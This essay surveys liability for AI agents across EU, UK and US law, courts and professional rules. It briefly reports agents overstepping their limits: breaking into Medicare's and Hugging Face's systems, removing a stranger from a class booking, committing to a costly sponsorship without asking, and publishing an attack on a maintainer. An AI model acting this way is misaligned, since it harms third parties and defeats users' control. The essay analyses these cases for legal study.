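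The FCA also focuses on what an agent does rather than on labels. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions.

These statements are therefore weaker evidence for deployer responsibility than they first appear. The argument for holding a retailer responsible is that it knows its own customers, staff and returns policy. Meta knows much less about a particular user's finances, but it can change the agent, which the retailer cannot do.

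### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act separates the provider's role from the deployer's more clearly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The provider has to build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

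Article 26 covers the deployer's side. A supermarket chain that used an agent to rank job applicants would have to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
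- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell its workers before using such a system on them, and tell applicants that it is using one to help decide about them.

Because the Article requires authority, a junior recruiter who can see that the ranking looks wrong but has to follow it anyway would not satisfy it. Even a trained recruiter with full authority could do little if the provider had given her no way to override the ranking, so each Article depends on the other.

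Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act is mainly about preventing harm, and these Articles don't entitle a wrongly rejected applicant to compensation. They also don't cover most everyday agents, including one that tidies up a web shop. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Deployers cannot inspect the model

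Critics of this view point out that a deployer cannot see why its agent acts as it does. The CMA expects a business that buys an agent to check that it was trained properly, but a shop cannot examine the model's training.

The shop can test the agent. Suppose it runs 200 old refund requests through the agent and finds no mistakes. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests. The test would catch a common fault but probably miss a rare one, and the provider might change the model the following week.

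Defenders can answer that employers can't observe their employees' thinking either, and manage by limiting what a new employee may do alone. The shop could likewise send every refund above £100 to a member of staff. This works for faults that the shop can anticipate or contain, but less well for a fault in the model that affects thousands of shops at once. Each shop would have to discover that fault separately, while the developer might be able to fix it for all of them.

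A better answer is that the shop could compensate the customer first and then claim the money back from its agent provider. The customer would not have to work out who was at fault. A bus company may likewise have to compensate passengers hurt by faulty brakes and then claim from the manufacturer. But whether the shop can recover the money depends on its contract with the provider. Treude's study of coding tools found terms that left most of the risk with the tools' customers, and a small shop can rarely change such terms. SCL's *When AI Acts* also notes that passing the risk to a supplier does not remove the deployer's own liability to the regulator.

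### Small firms and people without an employer

If responsibility comes with duties to test, monitor and keep records, large companies will find it much easier to bear than small organisations such as a dental practice with one dentist, which has no compliance department. Some small organisations may give up on useful agents. When the DRCF consulted businesses about agents, firms said that privacy rules took a long time to navigate, and that small organisations, startups and sole traders particularly needed guidance.

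But small firms already use equipment they don't fully understand. A dentist doesn't need to know how to build an X-ray machine, only how to use it as instructed, have it serviced and stop when something looks wrong. An injury to a patient is also no less serious because the practice is small. The EU AI Act makes a modest concession to small and medium-sized companies by capping their fines at the lower of its two maximums, and the FCA helps firms test agentic products through its AI Lab. The X-ray comparison holds only if the manufacturer has supplied usable instructions and safe settings. If an agent's provider hasn't, the practice's lack of expertise is a good reason to let it recover its losses from the provider, but not to leave the patient without compensation.

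The view is least useful for people who use agents outside any organisation. When someone uses Muse at home, one can call Meta the deployer, as the UK regulators in effect do, but then the argument is about the duties of builders. If someone downloads an open-source agent such as OpenClaw and runs it on a home computer, no company operates the agent for them, so the only people left to hold responsible are the user and whoever wrote the software.

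## The view that the companies building agents should carry the main burden

Suppose 50,000 online shops use the same refund agent, and each handles 200 refunds a month. A fault makes the agent pay the wrong person in 1 refund out of 20,000. An average shop would see this error about once in eight years and would probably put it down to bad luck. If the agent provider keeps logs of all 10 million refunds a month, it could find about 500 such errors each month and then correct the agent for every shop at once. If it had to pay £100 for each error in the meantime, it could cover the cost by charging each shop another £1 a month.

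The case for putting the main burden on builders is mostly that they decide how an agent behaves and what it may do without asking, that they see failures no single customer sees often enough to recognise, and that they can spread across all their customers a loss that might ruin one. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share.

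The case is weaker for a company that sells a downloadable agent and receives no information about it after the sale. People who accept the general argument also disagree about which company should pay, which losses it should cover, and what should excuse it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has turned much of this argument into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), entitles people to compensation for damage from a defective product without proof that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it online, and an AI provider as a manufacturer. It exempts free software developed outside any business. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. They could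 also cover an older agent after a major update, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including some careless uses, how it will interact with other products, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A warning is not enough to make a dangerous product safe, so an agent provider could not protect itself just by writing in the manual that agents sometimes act unpredictably. The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

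A harmful mistake does not by itself prove that an agent is defective, and neither does the existence of a better product. Courts will have to decide how many mistakes the public should expect from a scheduling agent, and it isn't obvious whether they should compare the agent with a careful receptionist, a rival product or the paper diary it replaced.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be very hard for a dental patient whose infection spread because an agent hid an urgent note, so the directive helps him in two ways. If he can show that his claim is plausible, the court can order the agent provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

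- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A missing log can count, if the law required one.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last presumption can also help him prove causation. He would not have to explain how the model works, or even why its workings make his case difficult. The company may try to rebut any of the presumptions.

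A manufacturer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence for some products. It can normally also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software still under its control, including an update. The receptionist's carelessness in approving the timetable would not reduce what the provider owed the patient, though the patient's own carelessness might. The provider also could not limit the patient's claim by contract, as coding-tool providers try to do with their users' claims.

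The patient could also sue the model developer if a defective model had made the agent defective. Either company could then have to pay him in full and try to recover a share from the other. The developer would have a defence if the agent provider's design or instructions had caused the defect.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property the owner uses only for work, and any data used for work, even if it also has personal uses. If a defective agent disabled a freelancer's laptop and destroyed her files, and she used both the laptop and the files for work and personal purposes, she could claim for the laptop but not the files. She also could not claim for data she could restore from a backup at no cost.

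The more important gap for agents is pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage to property or data. A traveller whose agent books the wrong £900 flight therefore gets no compensation under the directive. The directive doesn't cover privacy breaches or discrimination either, though other laws may. Since agents mostly send messages, make bookings and move money, many of their ordinary mistakes will fall outside the rules, and the directive works best for the rarer mistakes that injure someone.

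### Liability for whoever runs the model

A broader proposal appeared on an online forum after the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating an agent's actions as those of whoever deploys the model, which in its examples means whoever runs it. Anthropic would be liable if it ran its model Claude on Google's hardware, Google would be liable if it ran the Chinese model Kimi, and a person who ran DeepSeek at home would be liable for what it did. The builder would therefore be liable only when it also runs the model, as the companies behind the best-known closed models usually do.

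Despite its name, the proposal keeps a test of fault, which is whether a human who had done the same thing would be liable. In the discussion under the post, a commenter worries about a user whose home-made deck collapses after a chatbot's bad advice. The author replies that a private individual who gave that advice would not be liable, so the AI company should not be either. In effect, this test extends an employer's vicarious liability to software, much as Diamantis proposed.

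The author also wants to apply criminal law in this way, but the commenters' objections are more convincing, and the proposal would be stronger if it were limited to compensation. One commenter accepts that a dog's owner should pay when it bites someone, but not that the law should treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The author answers that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, but another commenter notes that American prosecutors rarely charge a corporation over a single crime by an ordinary employee. Many crimes also require intent. The author suggests looking for it in the model's recorded reasoning, but that record may not show why the agent acted, and a jury may not accept that software can intend anything.

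A company could also avoid liability by letting customers run its models themselves. But the author expects that many businesses would rather pay Anthropic to carry the risk than run a free model and carry it themselves. That is plausible for a bank, but less so for someone who wants a model that nobody supervises.

### The reasonable agent standard

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes judging the agent's design and gives a real case. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

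Heyneman chose the goal, but the agent came up with the sponsorship. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor for a result and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. A human contractor would be liable for those methods, but software cannot be, so Yao would hold liable the company that let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The comparison gives a good reason not to hold the user liable. Holding the company liable depends on the separate argument that it equipped the agent and failed to restrain it.

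Under Yao's "reasonable agent" standard, an agent's design must include four safeguards:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation first. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- When it gives advice on something important, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
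- It keeps records that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, a court may hold this against the company that controlled them.

The builder has a partial defence if the user chose to let the agent work without confirmation, but that choice must be informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Yao discusses an agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after he rejected its code. Its operator had given it broad freedom to respond and to blog. Yao argues that permission to send automatic replies does not cover publishing false accusations.

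Courts could apply much of this standard without understanding the model, because they can check whether a product requires the user's approval before spending $31,000. Yao complains that the approval requests in today's coding agents guard against technical risks, when users also need to be asked before an agent signs a contract in their name.

It is harder to judge whether a confirmation step is any good. A dental agent could describe exactly what it was about to do, showing the receptionist eleven names and eleven new times, but leave out the swollen jaw. Yao also concedes that users may come to click "yes" out of habit and that the standard needs experimental testing.

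| Proposal | Who pays | For what | Main ways to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The agent's manufacturer; also the model developer, if a defective model caused the problem | Injury; damage to property not used only for work; loss of private data | The product was not defective; nobody could have discovered the defect; the injured person was at fault |
| No-fault proposal | Whoever runs the model | Anything for which a human who did the same would be liable, including crimes | A human would not have been liable |
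| Yao's reasonable agent | The developer or deployer whose design lacked a safeguard, sometimes together with the user | Harm that the safeguard should have prevented | The design had the safeguards; the user knowingly gave them up |

The directive would not help Heyneman, because he lost only money. Under the no-fault proposal, a court would ask what a human assistant would owe after agreeing to a sponsorship without authority. Yao's standard gives the clearest answer, which is that the agent should have woken Heyneman or waited. The directive is more useful to the dental patient, who can claim for his injury even if the agent had a confirmation step and the receptionist clicked to confirm.

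### Google's defence that users can check

Builders often reply that users know AI makes mistakes and can check its work. Google made this argument in a Munich court and lost on 28 May 2026. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam, the overview stated that the publisher was known for dubious practices and linked it to unrelated companies. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested this search to people who typed in the publisher's name, and Google did not dispute this.

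PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they used their own words and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because no website had made those claims. It held that readers may take a self-contained answer at face value when nothing in it suggests that it is unreliable, and added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

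A simpler weakness of the defence is that the publisher was not the user. A stranger who reads that a company is a scam has little reason to spend ten minutes finding out whether it's true, and the company suffers if he doesn't. Google could have compared the overview with its sources. The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February, and a similar text still appeared eight days later.

The ruling is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition and no damages. Google is set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The company told The Decoder that its overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that no source contained the claims.

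German courts don't all agree. On 1 June a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the search company's own statements, because users understand that they come from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds this view closer to how AI search works in practice. However, the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly conflict with the Munich ruling. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend towards Munich's position in decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling will carry more weight than those of the lower courts.

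An overview only provides information, but part of the court's reasoning also applies to agents. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because it had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, which is also true of a company that runs its own shopping agent. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, welcomes the ruling because he thinks companies should not escape liability by replacing human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI, a reason that applies equally to deployers. Google was both builder and deployer, so the case does not settle who should be responsible when a newspaper buys its summaries from an AI company.

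### Self-driving cars in Britain

British law has already moved responsibility for self-driving cars from the human driver to a company. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must pass a test before the government authorises it to drive itself. The safety principles behind the test must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

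While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. She must still be fit to drive and must take over when the car signals her to, provided it gives enough warning. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee the journey instead. The regulator can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation. A company that hides safety information or gives false information can commit a crime, and so can its senior managers.

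Compensation works differently. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victim, who doesn't have to investigate the software first. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

This precedent is useful because it identifies one responsible company in advance and specifies exactly when the human's responsibility stops and resumes. A similar rule for agents might authorise a product to reschedule routine dental appointments. The receptionist would not be to blame for the agent's choices as long as it kept to that task. If it referred a patient with a swollen jaw to her, she would be responsible for dealing with him.

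But driving is one activity, with a highway code and a century of accident statistics, while the same agent may book a dentist, write software and negotiate a sponsorship within an hour. A regulator could test agents for a few well-defined jobs, but not a general-purpose agent for everything. The British scheme is also largely untried, and the government has aimed to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

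### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

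No ordinary end user had typed a careless instruction or ignored a warning, which is awkward for the view that responsibility belongs to whoever directs the agent. Medicare had not chosen the agent, agreed to its terms or had any chance to supervise it. If Medicare's portal had a weakness, that might be a reason to fix the portal, but it would hardly excuse the company whose agent got in.

Whether OpenAI is called the builder or the deployer makes little difference here. Under the no-fault proposal, the law would treat the breach as though OpenAI itself had entered the portal. Yao's standard would require confirmation before an agent took such a step, but no ordinary user was involved, so OpenAI would have to decide who should give it. European-style product liability would fit poorly because it does not cover a breach of privacy on its own.

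Another Australian case is less clear-cut. According to Axios, a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full and told his agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another person off the list. He did give an instruction, but a reasonable person who asks for a place in a full class expects to join a waiting list.

Liability is also limited because a victim who doesn't know about a breach cannot claim for it. The government didn't hear of the Medicare breach for three months, so a duty to report such incidents promptly would have helped Australia sooner than a right to sue.

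### Whether liability discourages testing

If an agent provider tests whether its product hides urgent notes, finds that it does, and sells it anyway, the provider's own report becomes the patient's best evidence. But if the provider never runs the test, the patient's lawyer has to show that a careful company would have done so.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability gives the leading developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new and poorly understood risks. This matters more for AI than for most products, because the public depends on the developers to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem.

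One commenter on the no-fault proposal partly answers this by arguing that a company gains nothing by staying ignorant of a danger if it has to pay whether or not it knew. It then has good reason to find the fault before it causes harm. The EU directive works partly in this way. A manufacturer that claims nobody could have discovered a defect is judged against the most advanced knowledge available, whatever its own staff knew, so it can't defend itself by saying it never ran a well-known test.

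This answer does more to encourage developers to investigate risks than to disclose them. Even under strict liability, a published test report can help claimants prove that a product was defective. With the newest models, a developer's own researchers may be the only people able to invent the right test, so even the most advanced knowledge available may depend on what the developer chose to study.

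Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers, but adds that government bodies or independent experts must have the power to check, in advance, that developers are investigating and reducing risks. This seems right. The British rules for self-driving cars already combine testing before authorisation with penalties for hiding safety information, so a company there cannot protect itself by keeping quiet.

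### Whether courts will impose strict liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its product, which is difficult without an agreed standard for what counts as careful.

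There is an economic reason for the courts' reluctance. Suppose an agent brings the public $100 million in benefits and causes $10 million in harm, but its developer earns only $8 million in profit. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the agent, and the public would be worse off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. The problem is smaller when the beneficiaries are paying customers, because the developer can raise its price, and larger for a free model that thousands of researchers use.

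Calo's doubt is about what judges will do, and legislators can go further, as the EU's have. Negligence law may also demand more of companies than its name suggests. Calo expects it to push them towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Lior notes that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. Ramakrishnan would make this a general rule. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The rule would probably cover an agent that broke into a booking system, but not one that chose an inconvenient flight.

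### Builders who do not know how their agents are used

Developers often know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the agents built on them. The objection is that holding developers liable for everything would be unfair and would lead them to forbid useful work that they cannot easily assess.

The EU rules deal with some of this. Under them, a product is judged by its reasonably foreseeable use, so a builder doesn't have to anticipate every strange thing a customer might try. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model and sells it counts as a manufacturer. If the modification caused the damage, the claim would be against that company, and the original developer could argue that its own model was not defective.

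Liability also gives builders a reason to find out how customers will use their agents and to limit those uses. They can ask customers what they intend to use an agent for, require approval before it enters a new field, or sell a version with fewer permissions. A company that sells a scheduling agent to dentists should know that some patients cannot wait. If one practice marks those patients with a green dot, the practice should tell the company, which can hardly know this otherwise.

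## The view that trained professionals should supervise agents under their own rules

On this view, qualified professionals should supervise agents and answer to their profession for the result, much as they already do for work they delegate to staff. For example, a dentist knows which of her patients are urgent, but the company that sells her practice a scheduling agent may not. She also knows that a swollen jaw can be serious, and she could lose her licence for ignoring one.

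Professions have developed their rules for delegation over a long time. Partners in law firms sign documents that junior lawyers drafted, and engineers approve drawings that technicians made. People who hold this view therefore want to extend the existing rules to agents, not write new ones. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a formal ethics opinion from the Alabama State Bar, states that AI creates no new duties for lawyers but puts old ones, such as competence, confidentiality and supervision, in a new setting.

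Professional discipline can also deal with carelessness that never leads to a lawsuit. Suppose an agent invents a precedent in a court document and the opposing lawyer notices. The client may have lost nothing, so he has no reason to sue, but his lawyer has still put a false statement before a court. She also has a lot to lose. If her licence lets her earn an extra $100,000 a year for 20 years, it is worth $2 million to her. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it costs her $2,000 on average, which is more than she would save by skipping an hour of checking. (How often regulators actually discipline anyone is a separate problem.)

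In most professions, a qualified person follows a similar procedure. She accepts a task only if she is competent to do it. She may delegate parts of it with suitable instructions, but she follows their progress, reviews the result and signs it. Her signature identifies one person who must answer to the client, the court or the regulator if something is wrong, even if somebody else did the work. These rules mostly settle who must answer for a mistake, but who pays for it still depends on negligence, contract and insurance.

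### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most US states have adopted in some form. Model Rule 5.3 requires a lawyer who supervises a nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. The lawyer is also responsible for the nonlawyer's misconduct if she ordered it, approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, partly to make clear that the rule covers outside services.

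The ABA applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Managers must set policies and train their staff. The opinion is mainly about software that produces text, but state bars have since had to consider software that takes actions.

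In February 2026, Oregon's bar issued an opinion on agents that talk to prospective clients on a law firm's website. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) summarises its answer to whether lawyers may use them: "Yes, qualified." The lawyer must understand how the agent reacts to particular prompts and monitor it so that it doesn't seem to create a lawyer-client relationship, promise services the firm can't deliver or guarantee a result. The opinion relies on Rule 5.3, but it applies the rule to the lawyer's supervision of the company providing the service and doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant.

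California has written the most detailed guidance on agents. The state's Supreme Court asked for it in August 2025, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prohibits lawyers from letting an agent decide substantive legal questions, give legal advice, or prepare and file court documents without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer. The more autonomy an agent has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. A footnote derives the duty to supervise "technological agents" from the lawyer's duty of competence, not from the rule on assistants.

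A lawyer who properly chooses, instructs and monitors an assistant may not be in breach of Rule 5.3 when the assistant makes a mistake. California's guidance, however, makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Taken literally, that would rule out the kind of agent Oregon allows, because a prospective client who writes at two in the morning won't wait for a lawyer to approve each reply. Yet the guidance also mentions autonomous client intake as an example of what agents do. The bar could help lawyers by explaining which outputs they may review after the agent has acted.

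The formal rules have changed less than the guidance. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add comments to six existing rules. Lawyers would have to verify every authority they cite to a court, including that it isn't fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI. The change to the rule on assistants concerns how lawyers instruct their human staff in using AI, so an AI agent still wouldn't count as an assistant under that rule. A second public consultation on the proposals closed on 6 August 2026.

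Other bars have taken the same approach. Alabama's opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to agents as well as chatbots, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, are 96 pages long and include separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and using AI to record conversations.

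### An agent that files a court document

Suppose Maria Ortiz, a lawyer in Sacramento, represents a roofer whose customer owes him $80,000. The customer has asked the court to dismiss the claim, and Ortiz must respond by Friday. She wants an agent to research the law, draft the response and file it.

Before the agent starts, Ortiz must understand under California's guidance how far it can act without her, what data it can reach and how it tends to fail. She must also limit its access to her firm's systems. She gives it only the roofer's folder, because an agent that could read all her files might include a confidential fact from another client's case in the roofer's response.

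The agent finds nine cases. Ortiz has to read them, because a search for their names would show that they exist but not that they support her argument. One is real but quoted out of context. Existing rules cover this step well, since lawyers have always had to check a junior colleague's citations.

The draft is harder to check. The customer once admitted the debt in a text message, but the agent judged the message unimportant and left it out. Under the guidance, the lawyer decides strategy, so whether to use the message was her decision. But she could read the whole draft without learning that the agent had made that decision for her. She could ask the agent for a list of what it had left out, although that list might be incomplete too. It would be safer for her to write down the main arguments before opening the draft.

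The guidance is clearest about filing. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to the court, and an AI system may not file autonomously. Suppose Ortiz approves the response on Thursday evening, and the agent then corrects a page number and files the new version. No lawyer has reviewed that version, so the guidance forbids filing it. The guidance leaves unclear whether the agent may file the approved version unchanged. Ortiz can avoid the question by locking the document or filing it herself.

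Other steps besides filing are hard to undo. While preparing the response, the agent might tidy the roofer's folder and delete photos that look like duplicates but are evidence. The guidance calls for access controls and other safeguards, but it doesn't require approval before a deletion. A rule that listed irreversible actions and required a lawyer to approve each one would be more useful here than a general duty to supervise.

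The legal software company Filevine proposes something close to this in National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026). No agent could email a client, an opponent or a court until a person clicked to release the message. Filevine also sorts tasks by colour. An agent may do "green" tasks alone, such as scheduling or opening a folder for a new enquiry. It may prepare "yellow" tasks, such as a research memo, for a lawyer to check. It may not act on its own in "red" tasks, such as final settlement negotiations.

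The green category is riskier than it looks. Suppose someone emails the firm about an accident that happened two years ago tomorrow. California generally allows two years to sue for personal injury. The agent correctly recognises a new enquiry, opens a folder and asks staff to check for conflicts of interest. If no lawyer reads the email until Monday, the claim may have expired by then. As with the swollen jaw, a professional would probably have noticed the urgency.

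Ortiz must also consider telling her client, the roofer, how she is using AI, and check whether the court requires disclosure. If she bills by the hour and spends three hours instructing the agent and checking its work, she may charge for those three hours, not the ten she would have needed without it. A general subscription to the software normally counts as overhead, so she shouldn't bill the roofer separately for it.

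But California's guidance doesn't specify which of the agent's actions she must record. Filevine recommends saving the agent's "reasoning log" in the client's file for high-stakes tasks. A record of which files the agent opened, changed and sent would be more reliable than the agent's own account of its reasoning.

The guidance also sets no limit on how many agents or cases one lawyer may supervise. If Ortiz needs three hours to check each response properly and has six hours a day for it, she can responsibly file two a day, but the agents could draft fifty. A general duty of competence implies that she shouldn't sign the other forty-eight, but nobody outside the firm would easily find out if she did.

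Medicine has a precedent for a fixed limit on how much one professional supervises at once. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, pays anaesthetists for directing the work of others on up to four operations at the same time. Four would be the wrong number for legal agents, since a response to a court motion doesn't need continuous attention, and cases vary too much for any single limit to suit them all. A bar could instead require firms to record how long each review took, so that someone who approved a 20-page response in two minutes would have to explain why.

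### Auditors

In Britain, an individual auditor signs the audit report in her own name on behalf of her firm. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on agents in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator. GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human* notes that the FRC was not reacting to failed audits and that people remain accountable for the work.

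The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is mostly for the central teams that develop an audit firm's tools. This is sensible, because an auditor in the field can't do much about a badly designed agent. The FRC worries that a tool will produce bad output, that staff will misuse good output, and that the firm's method won't meet auditing standards even if the tool works perfectly. An auditor might misuse good output by, for example, asking a tool to find leases in a pile of contracts and then treating its answer as a summary of everything important in them.

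Firms can reduce these risks through the design of the tool, internal testing, staff training and human review. More of one can justify less of another. For example, staff may not need to review a tool's output as closely if it has done well in tests and they know how to use it. For agents, the FRC adds "control points", where the agent must stop so that a person can check its work or authorise the next step. A firm might set one before the agent contacts another system, or after a certain amount of work.

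The guidance gives two examples that require very different amounts of checking. In the first, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The auditor must still read the minutes, because the hypothetical firm doubts that current models are consistent enough for her to skip them. The tool helps her concentrate on the important parts and may spot something she missed.

In the second, a tool reads a company's sales contracts and looks for signs that the company may have recorded revenue incorrectly, such as refund terms or bonuses. It gives each contract a risk score, and the auditors test those that score above a threshold. By default, nobody checks how the tool classified each contract. The auditors check whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and the tool requests help when its confidence is low.

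Suppose 200 of 5,000 contracts are high-risk. In trials on similar contracts, the tool finds 90% of the high-risk ones, so the firm can expect it to miss about 20. If the firm lowers the threshold, the tool might miss only 10, but the auditors would have to test more contracts. The firm can decide how many misses to accept by considering what its other audit tests would catch. The firm is then relying on measurements of the tool instead of having someone read all 5,000 contracts.

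The auditors must record in the audit file that they used the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it chose, what risks it found and what tests they then did. The firm keeps the technical documentation centrally. Firms may also need to test a tool again after an update or before using it for something new. They usually can't examine the data used to train the underlying model. The FRC treats this as a possible reason for more testing, but not as a reason to prohibit the tool.

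### Brokers, doctors and engineers

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision and to assign each registered employee to a supervisor. An AI agent isn't a registered employee, so the firm must decide for itself who supervises the agent.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the loop, how to track what the agent does and how to restrict it. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, writes that firms already use or are exploring agents that execute trades. A supervisor can't approve each trade if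 the agent makes hundreds a minute, so the firm would need to set limits in advance, such as a maximum loss per day.

These are suggestions, and Ruppert writes that the article creates no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes good logs and clear limits on an agent's authority as "emerging as baseline expectations", although FINRA had not yet changed its rules. If a firm's agent caused losses, FINRA could still consider the firm's system of supervision unreasonable under the existing rule.

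The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted a statement on AI in 2024. Under the statement, a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the patient's care. If she follows the AI's recommendation, she should be able to justify the treatment on medical grounds, and if she departs from it, she should record why. This works for software that suggests a diagnosis but fits less well with an agent that orders a test or changes an appointment before the doctor has formed an opinion.

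Doctors also delegate to people who are themselves accountable. When a British doctor asks a suitable colleague to carry out a procedure, she answers for her decision to delegate, and the colleague answers for how he does it. If she gives the task to an agent instead, no colleague answers for how it is done, so either she takes on that responsibility as well or nobody in the profession does.

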